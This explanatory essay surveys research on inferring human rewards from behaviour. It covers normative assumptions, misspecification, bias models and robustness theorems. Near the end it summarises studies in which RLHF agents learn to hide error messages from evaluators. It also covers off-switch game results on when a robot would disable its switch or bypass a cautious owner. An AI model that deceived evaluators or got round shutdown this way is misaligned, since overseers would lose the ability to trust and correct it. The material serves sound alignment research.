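In Bayesian terms, the missing piece is a prior over planners. The probability of seeing policy π from a person with reward R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners, and it has no value until someone supplies P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind *normative assumptions*. They concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and a machine can't derive them from observation alone. We often agree about what other people want and when they have slipped up, so we must share some of these assumptions.

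Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of a problem raised by the philosopher David Hume, who argued that facts about what *is* cannot show what *ought* to be without some further premise. Here her behaviour is the "is" and her reward is the "ought". The parallel is not exact, because what a person wants may itself be a fact about her. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats values as psychological facts. On that view, the missing premise might just be a claim about psychology.

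Even if we could look inside someone's head, we would need assumptions to work out their reward. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, yet they lead to the same move. If Alice were a program, we could tell from her code whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the names in the code meant what they appeared to mean. A brain has no such labels, so scientists would have to make assumptions about which activity in it represents a want.

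The choice of assumptions matters more if the machine can influence what people do. An advertising system might push people into buying something and then infer that they like it. The purchases fit a rational person who now wants the product, but they also fit a person whose wants haven't changed and whose choices the adverts have overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann define *overriding* as putting someone in a situation where her behaviour serves her own reward badly. This definition has the awkward result that leaving the smoker to make her own mistakes counts as overriding her, while forcing her to act rationally does not. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it leaves out self-determination.

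### Why prediction is not enough

A machine could avoid this problem by imitating people. Each explanation of the smoker predicts the same behaviour, so a machine could use any of them if it only had to act as she would.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why that may not be good enough. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to extract from this table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered this problem far from solved, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

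Inferring the reward is difficult because we want machines to make better decisions than we do. In ordinary machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of the smoker would buy cigarettes exactly when she would. To do better, the machine needs an error model, meaning a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Christiano writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." More data about her behaviour can't supply the error model, because the data doesn't show which of her choices were mistakes.

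He doubts that we can simply get the answer from science. The most principled account of the brain might be that it optimises reproductive success, which most people would not want a machine to pursue for them. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks where people are close to rational, such as driving from one place to another, but they probably won't work for designing a city or running a company.

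### Modelling particular mistakes

One reply is to model the mistakes psychologists know about. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain the smoker's behaviour. Suppose a cigarette gives her 4 points of pleasure at once and takes away 10 points through poor health three days later, and k is 1. Today the cigarette is worth 4 − 10/4, or 1.5 points, so she smokes it. But a cigarette ten days from now is worth 4/11 − 10/14, or about −0.35, so she plans not to smoke that one. When the day comes, she will smoke it too. With the ordinary discount factor γ, her choice would depend on the sign of 4 − 10γ³ however far off the cigarette was, so she would always act as she had planned.

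A person with this bias may be *naive* and expect to stick to her plan, or *sophisticated* and avoid temptation because she knows she will feel it. Evans and colleagues used simple maps with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. On two of three trips, the person ended up at a doughnut shop. On the other, she took a long detour to the café that kept her away from the doughnut shops. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as random error. Their own model, which included it, gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café.

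They also asked 50 people, and 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This nearly even split suggests that many people don't just count choices, but it doesn't show that they agree on the answer. Another 120 people, who had first seen her go to the café on two earlier trips, rated temptation highest among the explanations.

This method can succeed where the ordinary one fails because it makes the normative assumption that the reward before discounting is what the person really wants and that impatience is an error. Someone who thought that only present pleasure matters could use the same equations and treat the person's long-term plans as the error.

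A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a hole lies near two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole however much she values each reward, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which reveals her preference.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people who plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. Their system can therefore infer a person's goal even from a plan that fails.

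### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But a machine that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

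Researchers have tried to have a neural network learn the planner. Because of the no-free-lunch result, they had to make assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the machine knows what she wants in some of the tasks or that she is close to optimal. When they assumed she was close to optimal, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then let it adjust to her while it learned her rewards.

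The tests used 12 kinds of simulated people on grids of 14 by 14 squares. One kind planned perfectly, and five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or hyperbolic discounting. The other six were versions of these that also made Boltzmann-style random errors. The researchers measured how much of the best possible reward a machine would earn by acting on what it had inferred:

| Method | Average share of the best possible reward |
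|---|---|
| Assume that people choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without either of the further assumptions, the machine learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Yet it predicted what they would do when the walls moved better than any other method, for all 12 kinds of person. Anyone who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have picked the one whose inferred rewards were least accurate.

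Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about learning biases because neural networks are imperfect planners. When the simulated person made no mistakes, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their averages across all 12 kinds of simulated person give learning more support. The exact planner averaged only 71.9%, because it assumed near-perfect choices and scored below 9% with two of the noisy kinds. Better networks would reduce the loss from approximate planning, but the method's assumptions would remain. One of them, that people plan the same way across tasks, is strong, since someone may be careful with money and careless about her health. With real people, researchers also have no known correct rewards to check the results against.

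Skalse and Abate doubt that any behavioural model, learned or written by hand, will be entirely right outside very narrow settings. A full account of how people's desires lead to their actions would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

### Asking people about their mistakes

The smoker has told us that she wants to stop. Her statement is part of her behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and the indifferent planner explains the statement just as well as it explains the smoking. To count the statement as evidence about her reward, the machine has to make the normative but widely shared assumption that people usually know what they want and mean what they say.

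A person's other values can also show that a choice was a mistake. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. If the machine has already learned that Ben hates anchovies, the most likely explanation is that he picked up the wrong can. De Font-Reaulx argues that we want many things because of what they lead to, and that a machine could use these connections to predict values that a person has never shown. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom.

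De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome to a person as its own reward plus the difference she believes it makes to the chances of other things she cares about. Suppose a smoking habit is worth 4 points in pleasure and a serious illness is worth −100. If a man believes that smoking raises his risk of illness by one percentage point, he will value the habit at 4 − 1, or 3 points. If it actually raises the risk by 20 percentage points, he would value it at 4 − 20, or −16 points, with accurate beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help such a man smoke.

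This man, unlike the woman, might never say that he wants to stop, so the machine would have to know what he believes. His behaviour doesn't fully reveal that either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's actions leave open what it believes about how the world works, and what the agent might therefore do when conditions change.

### Do language models already share our assumptions?

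People often write about temptation, regret and changing their minds. A language model trained on that writing may have learned the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought someone would have to build in.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, found some support for this. They tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3, now at least two generations out of date, against a large collection of real human decisions. The models expected people to choose more rationally than they did. But when the models inferred what people wanted from their choices, their inferences correlated very highly with those made by other people, because we also tend to assume that others are rational when we interpret what they do. So the models may well share our assumptions, including the wrong ones. For example, an observer who overestimates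 the smoker's rationality will conclude that she likes cigarettes more than she does.

Other researchers use a language model as one part of a Bayesian calculation. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model lists what an agent might want and estimates how likely each action would be in each case, and a separate program applies Bayes' rule. With GPT-4o, the results correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, and the method consistently did better than asking the model to reason through the problem by itself. The researchers had no human answers for the same task, so they relied on similar earlier experiments to argue that the method matches people's intuitions.

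*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies much the same idea to a robot that helps a person build something without knowing the design she has in mind. For each possible design, a language model predicts what she would do and compares the prediction with what she has done. The language model replaces the Boltzmann formula as the planner.

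None of this contradicts the theorem, because text is also human behaviour, and an indifferent planner could have produced every sentence ever written about regret. A language model avoids the problem by treating what people write about their wants and mistakes as mostly accurate. This assumption is sensible and much richer than any a researcher could write down as a formula. But researchers usually test it by checking for agreement with human judgement, which can't detect errors that nearly everyone makes.

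It also doesn't settle what to do when words and actions conflict, as they can in language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both what language-model agents value and how imperfectly they act on it. In games, agents without an assigned persona gave more weight to their own payoff, and less to other players and the environment, than their answers to questions had predicted. As with the smoker, the mismatch could come from the answers or from the choices.

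A careful assistant would at least notice when a person's stated preferences don't determine what she would choose. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to notice this. If the smoker tells her assistant that she wants to quit and later asks it to order cigarettes, the assistant may act on its guess about what she prefers and present the decision as hers.

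## How much harm does a slightly wrong model of people do?

A model can predict what people do almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they want. Steinhardt explains how in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. Machine learning adjusts a model until its predictions match the observations. If one setting of the model is exactly true, enough data will generally lead to it, and to the right values for the latent variables, which nobody observes. If no setting is true, the model is *misspecified*, and the setting that predicts best may give the latent variables the wrong values. In value learning, the reward is a latent variable.

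### A thousand regretted snacks

Suppose a woman chooses between crisps and fruit every afternoon. She takes the crisps seven times out of ten and regrets it. On reflection, fruit is worth half a point more to her, but at the moment of choosing, temptation adds 1.35 points to the crisps. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and has no term for temptation infers that crisps are worth ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points, more to her than fruit.

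With n observations, the standard error of this estimate is 1/√(n × 0.7 × 0.3). If she keeps taking crisps 70% of the time, the machine becomes surer and stays wrong:

| Afternoons observed | Estimated preference for crisps | Standard error | Odds the machine gives its estimate against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 8 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 2 billion to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.07 | over 10⁹² to 1 |

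The last column assumes that both values started with equal probability. The machine couldn't detect its error from the data, because she chooses crisps 70% of the time, as it predicts. But if she ordered her snacks a week ahead, when temptation doesn't affect her, she would choose crisps only 38% of the time, and the machine would still predict 70%.

This differs from *overfitting*, where a model fits noise because it has too little data. Steinhardt's example is a straight line fitted to a curve. For the curve y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 for data between x = 0 and x = 1, and a slope of 5 for data between x = 2 and x = 3. More data from the same range makes the estimate of the slope more precise but doesn't make the line match the curve.

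A missing variable can have subtler effects. In another of Steinhardt's examples, people want cold drinks on hot days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may attribute their choices to something else that correlates with hot weather. It may also assign the drinks nearly equal values, as if people hardly cared which one they got, because the unexplained variation then looks like noise.

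Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred value by whether it predicts well in many different situations, including ones nobody has observed. Ordering ahead would expose the error about the crisps. He admits it is unclear how to train a model this way, since the unobserved situations provide no data. One commenter on his essay objects that a capable AI would not keep fitting a line to an obvious curve, because it would try other kinds of model until one fitted. That seems right for curves, but an AI that considered temptation as an explanation would still have to decide whether those 1.35 points belong to what the woman wants or to her mistakes, which is the same problem of the unknown planner.

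Steinhardt and Evans point out that even a wide range of tests may not show whether a model of a person's values is correct. The theory that a smoker values smoking can predict his behavior in many situations and still be false.

### What a machine can misread

Steinhardt and Evans list several things besides a person's biases that a machine can get wrong. One is what the person was able to do. If the machine treats an impossible action as one she could have taken, it may infer that she strongly wanted to avoid it.

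Suppose a restaurant has run out of steak, and a customer picks pasta over salad on three visits. Under one hypothesis, steak is worth 3 to her, pasta 1 and salad 0. Under the second, the values of steak and pasta are swapped. With β = 1 and the right menu, her three choices favour the second hypothesis by only about 2 to 1. If the machine's menu wrongly includes steak, they favour it by about 400 to 1. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, studied errors of this kind, which in some cases can be catastrophic.

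Deciding what counts as an action is hard too. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, people could disagree about whether the blow shows anything about the pilot's values. A program that labels actions in videos will either count the blow as an action or leave it out, probably without its designers noticing.

The machine can also be wrong about what the person knew. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the machine assumes she knew the opening hours, it will infer that she wanted a walk. Similarly, if someone keeps resetting a forgotten password, a machine that assumes she remembers it may infer that she enjoys resetting passwords.

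Long-term plans are hard to infer because companies mostly have short records of many people and few complete records of one person's life. Even a long record may have systematic gaps. It might show a student reading course notes online every evening but not the exam she passed or the job she got because of it.

In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. The tedium takes 1 point away from her, and the machine has to infer how many points finishing is worth to her. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. After Alice has waited six days, a model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1 point to her. When she finishes on the ninth day, the model attributes her choices mostly to noise, and its estimate returns almost to where it started.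 A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Choosing the model that predicts best can make this worse. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring work is right on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal but has a few details wrong might be right on only 98%, so we would choose the first model. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, that model would wrongly predict that she would ignore it.

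### Which errors the standard models tolerate

These examples show that a wrong model can do harm. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard behavioural models can survive. Let f be the behavioural model that the machine assumes and g the way people really behave. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward is R\*, the machine sees the policy g(R\*) and settles on a reward R for which f(R) = g(R\*). The model f is *robust* to g if this always gives the machine a reward equivalent to the true one:

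f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂, for all R₁ and R₂

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The looser one requires the two rewards to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the machine can't find or carry out the best policy and has to choose among worse ones. The definition also requires that f lead to an equivalent reward when people do behave according to f, and that f can also produce every policy g produces.

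If f meets the first of these requirements, it is robust to another model g exactly when

g = f ∘ t

where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. People may depart from the model, in other words, only by acting as it would expect of someone with an equivalent reward.

In the Boltzmann-rational model, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, so a machine with unlimited data still ranks policies correctly.

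| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of mistakes, as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Only behaviour that it would expect under some reward with the same best policies | A wrong weight on entropy |

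The assumption of perfect choice leaves no room for error. Any change to a reward that keeps the same best actions also keeps the same behaviour, so the formula g = f ∘ t gives back f itself.

Maximum entropy lies between the other two. In the earlier example, a driver can turn left onto one road or right towards a fork with two more. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and values each right-hand road 0.2 points more than the left-hand one, she turns left 45% of the time. An entropy-maximising driver who valued all three roads equally would turn left only a third of the time. A machine that assumes maximum entropy therefore wrongly infers that she prefers the left-hand road, by about 0.49 points, even though her choices were sensible.

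Boltzmann rationality is the safest of the three, but its condition must hold in every state. The woman with the crisps violates it because she chooses the worse option most often, and the guarantee fails if there is even one such temptation.

### When a tiny error becomes a large one

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about how the world works. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors of this kind would still give nearly the right ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that there is no such guarantee.

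To do this, they needed to measure how far apart two rewards are. Their *STARC distance* first removes the differences that shaping and redistribution can make, then rescales both rewards to the same size, and then compares them. The rescaling is needed because the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers puts a reward far from the same reward multiplied by 100, though both lead to the same behaviour, and puts a preference of 0.01 points for tea close to one of 0.01 points for coffee, though they are opposite. The STARC distance runs from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Every reward that favours some policies over others is 0.5 away from a reward that favours none.

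A model is now ε-robust to g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε. Write f_γ for a model that assumes the discount factor γ. If potential shaping doesn't change the behaviour it predicts, which is true of all three standard models, then

if γ₁ ≠ γ₂, f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5

The theorem requires only that actions sometimes affect what happens next. The same result holds for transition probabilities if the model ignores redistribution. In both cases, the theorem applies however small the error is.

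For example, suppose a runner would gain 1,000 points from a race next month and lose 903 by training for it this month. She would like to value points next month at 0.91 of points this month, which makes training worth 910 − 903, or 7 points. Staying at home is worth 6, so she ought to train. But she is slightly more impatient than that and acts on a discount factor of 0.90, which makes training worth −3, so she almost never does it. Now suppose a machine is given the correct values for the race and for staying at home, but assumes that she acts on 0.91. To explain why she stays at home, it has to infer that she would lose 913 points by training, so it advises her not to train.

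An error of 0.01 in the discount factor changed the estimate by 10 points because the race was worth 1,000. If the race had been worth 10, the estimate would have changed by 0.1. The theorem covers every reward function, including those in which huge gains and losses nearly cancel out, and one bad case breaks the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too. But some real decisions are like the runner's, with large costs now and large benefits later.

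They proved a similar result about small errors in the policy itself, which could come from a slightly wrong model or a limited sample of someone's choices. A model can withstand such errors only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition for any distance below 1. Suppose one person prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 points and another prefers coffee to tea by the same amount. At β = 1, the first chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Their preferences are opposite, but telling them apart would take tens of thousands of choices and a nearly perfect model.

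This is usually less serious than it sounds, because the first person loses only 0.01 points if she is given coffee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent, who may be rare. But someone can also look indifferent because she chooses carelessly. At β = 0.01, a person with a preference worth a whole point behaves the same way. Many people may choose a pension carelessly, and a small error in the model could then reverse an important preference.

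### A more reassuring bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had already asked whether better models of people lead to better inferences in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They also started with a worst case. In any problem where actions vary continuously, and for any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error in the machine's estimate of the reward parameters θ is more than half of the largest possible.

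The proof relies on a very strange hypothetical person. In the example, people choose a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. The hypothetical person follows the model exactly unless her θ is below 0.001, in which case she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around the one the machine observed. The interval can be so small that her behavior almost matches the model overall, even though the machine's only observation falls inside it.

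Hong and colleagues doubted that real people are like this, so they looked for conditions that would rule it out. Their main condition, *strong log-concavity*, means roughly that people respond to rewards in a consistent way. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never leads her to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(π\* ‖ π̃)

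Here θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter and θ\* is the true one. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. It compares the person's real policy π\* with the assumed policy π̃ in the states she visits. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on θ.

The bound means that improving the model must eventually improve the inferred reward, but it doesn't guarantee a small error. In the crisps example, D and c are both about 0.21, so the bound allows a squared error of about 2. The actual squared error is 1.8, and the machine gets the sign of her preference wrong. Progress may also be slow, because reducing the error in θ tenfold can require reducing D a hundredfold.

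Hong and colleagues also bounded D when a person has the wrong discount factor. With two actions and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their bound is 4.4 times the largest reward. For the runner, this is over 4,000, which is far too loose to be useful. Their result doesn't conflict with the theorem about discount factors, because both allow large errors when the rewards are large.

Skalse and Abate criticise this analysis on other grounds, because it uses the ordinary distance between parameters, assumes that only one reward fits the data best, and does not establish how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues had themselves found a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails. Similarly, statisticians have found that in Bayesian inference more generally, the measure of closeness determines whether two nearly identical models can lead to opposite conclusions.

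### Testing wrong models

Hong and colleagues found nothing like their worst case in experiments. They first used three small grids with a goal, some lava and a nearer "waypoint" worth 1 point. The machine had to infer how much more the goal was worth. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a different direction from the one chosen. Some simulated people underestimated this chance and others were too short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew with either bias, but without sudden jumps.

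They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. The results were similar for simulated players who misjudged the engine's power and for players who were still learning. The researchers also recorded ten real players and trained a program to imitate them. These players didn't allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A machine that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers blended the imitation of the real players into its model.

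This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The machine had to infer only one number, and its model of the person moved straight towards the correct one. In practice, researchers don't know the correct model, and might fix one bias while leaving another that had been cancelling it out.

*Human irrationality* compared a wider range of biases. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and simulated people with eight kinds of bias or noise, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The machine had to identify the person's reward from 64 candidates. When it knew her bias exactly, seven of the eight kinds could make her reward easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, given enough data and the right strength of bias. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

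They found the same in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the machine considered four possible rewards:

| How far ahead the driver planned | Typical probability the machine gave to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

With four candidates, 25% is no better than guessing. The most far-sighted driver merged between the same two cars whichever reward she had. The short-sighted drivers also merged if they didn't care much about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they did, so their mistakes helped reveal their reward. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

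The benefit depends on the machine knowing about the bias. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences were often so bad that it would have done better to ignore the person and keep its prior. Suppose a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she never considers a bigger one farther away. The machine infers that the bigger one can't be worth much more to her. The measure in these experiments also penalised confident mistakes heavily, which is reasonable if a machine will act on its beliefs.

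An approximate model was often good enough. A machine that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a machine that correctly assumed the person was short-sighted but assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. These results suggest that designers should identify the main biases in a task before trying to measure them precisely. However, the people were simulated, and each had only one bias.

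### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who judge an AI's work can also mislead it because they don't know everything it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the evaluator sees only part of the AI's behaviour, but the training method assumes she sees all of it. They proved that training this way can reward an AI for making its work look better than it is, which they call *deceptive inflation*, and for going to unnecessary trouble to make a good impression, which they call *overjustification*.

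Suppose an agent installs a program, where a working installation is worth 1 point and a failed one is worth 0. The agent's method works half the time. A failure produces an error message, and an evaluator who sees no message assumes the installation worked. If the agent leaves the messages visible, its average rating is 0.5, which matches the average value of its work. If it hides them, its average rating rises to 1 but the value of its work doesn't change, so training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide error messages.

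Suppose another agent's installations work 90% of the time but run silently, and the evaluator guesses that silent installations work half the time, so she rates them 0.5 on average. The agent could print a full report, which would show her whether the installation worked but waste time worth 0.2 points. Its average rating would then be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Training favours the report because it raises the rating, even though it lowers the value of the agent's work from 0.9 to 0.7.

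One remedy is to model what the evaluator believes. If she compares two pieces of work after seeing o₁ and o₂, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(first preferred) = exp(β E[G | o₁]) / (exp(β E[G | o₁]) + exp(β E[G | o₂]))

where G is the total reward and E[G | o] is what she expects it to be, given what she saw. A machine that used this formula, and knew that she took silence for success, would not treat her approval of a hidden failure as a sign that she likes failures.

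But even with the correct formula, the machine may be unable to determine the reward. If two outcomes always look the same to her and she thinks them equally likely, her ratings depend only on their average value, just as the woman's orders at the café revealed only the average value of curry and soup. Lang and colleagues showed that this kind of ambiguity can remain no matter how much feedback the machine receives.

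It is also hard to know exactly what an evaluator believes. In a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Patrick Forré instead require only a model flexible enough to include the evaluator's real beliefs among its possibilities, and they propose building one from large pretrained AI models. A more flexible model is more likely to include those beliefs, but it also leaves more rewards that fit the same feedback.

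## Does uncertainty make a machine accept being switched off?

A machine with a wrong model of people may act confidently against their interests, so people need to be able to stop it. Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Russell and his colleagues argue that a machine that is unsure of its objective has a reason to let people switch it off.

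### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this argument into a simple game. Suppose a robot gardener is considering whether to fell an old tree. It gives a 60% probability to its owner wanting more light, in which case felling the tree is worth 40 points to her. It gives the other 40% to her loving the tree, in which case felling it is worth −30. The robot has three options:

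- *act*, which means felling the tree without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch first
- *wait*, which means telling her the plan and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off
- *switch itself off*, which leaves the tree standing and is worth 0.

Acting is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30, or 12 points. If the owner never makes mistakes, she will allow the plan when it is worth 40 and switch the robot off when it is worth −30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0, or 24 points, so the robot waits, even though nobody has programmed it to value its off switch. It also has no reason to switch itself off, because that would be worth 0.

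The same reasoning works for any beliefs about the value of the action, U. A faultless person blocks the action whenever U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Without her, the robot can get only the larger of E[U] and 0. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between the two:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is the smaller of the average benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off and the average harm the person prevents by being able to stop it. For the tree these are 24 and 12, so Δ is 12. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. This result is the main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

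They compare it to a standard result about the *value of information*. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. The owner's decision is such evidence, because the robot learns from it whether U is positive or negative.

The robot must expect her decision to depend on what the tree is worth to her. If it thought she would decide by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 6 points, half the 12 it expects from acting, so it would act. Similarly, a robot can accept shutdown by its owner and still protect itself from lightning, because lightning is just as likely to switch it off when its plan is good as when it is bad.

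The theorem also assumes that she makes no mistakes and knows everything relevant that the robot knows, that waiting has no downside, that the robot reasons correctly from a correct model, and that it can learn more about what she wants only from her decision. Later work has relaxed each of these assumptions.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

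24 × (1 − e) − 12 × e = 24 − 36e

Acting is worth 12, so the robot waits only if e is below ⅓. This limit falls quickly as the robot becomes surer that she wants the tree gone:

| Probability that she wants the tree gone | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | The robot waits only if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| 80% | 26 | 32 | 16% |
| 95% | 36.5 | 38 | 3.8% |
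| 99% | 39.3 | 39.6 | 0.8% |

If the robot is 100% sure that its action is good, it has nothing to gain from waiting and will act if there is any chance that the person will wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

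They also studied a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as Boltzmann rationality predicts. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as U increases. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which is larger when the robot is less sure of U and her decision depends more strongly on it. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

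*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of mistakes the person makes. It showed that the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

Suppose the owner wrongly blocks a good plan with probability f and wrongly allows a bad one with probability g. Waiting is then worth 24 × (1 − f) − 12 × g. If she never allows a bad plan but blocks more than half of the good ones, waiting is worth less than 12, so the robot fells the tree without asking. The robot bypasses her because she is too cautious, even though many owners would want it to respect their caution.

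#### Learning from choices, and the cost of asking

In these games, the robot's uncertainty is assumed. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) instead had a robot first learn from a person's choices. Their example robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto by seeing which of two amounts she prefers, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep to the old one or let her choose. They proved that when she makes random mistakes, the robot will leave the choice to her only if it is still unsure what she likes.

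They also simulated 1,000 people who each made 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of what the person liked never deferred to her. Three robots that kept an approximate posterior sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference. The first result follows directly from the theory, because a robot that treats its best guess as certain allows for the person's mistakes but not its own. That result matters in practice because many machine learning systems produce only a single estimate.

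Asking usually takes time too. If interrupting the owner loses 2 points, a robot that is 60% sure about the tree will still ask, because a faultless answer is worth 12 points to it. A robot that is 95% sure will not ask, because the answer is worth only 1.5 points. Benavoli and colleagues showed that with any such penalty, a robot that is certain never asks, even if the person is faultless.

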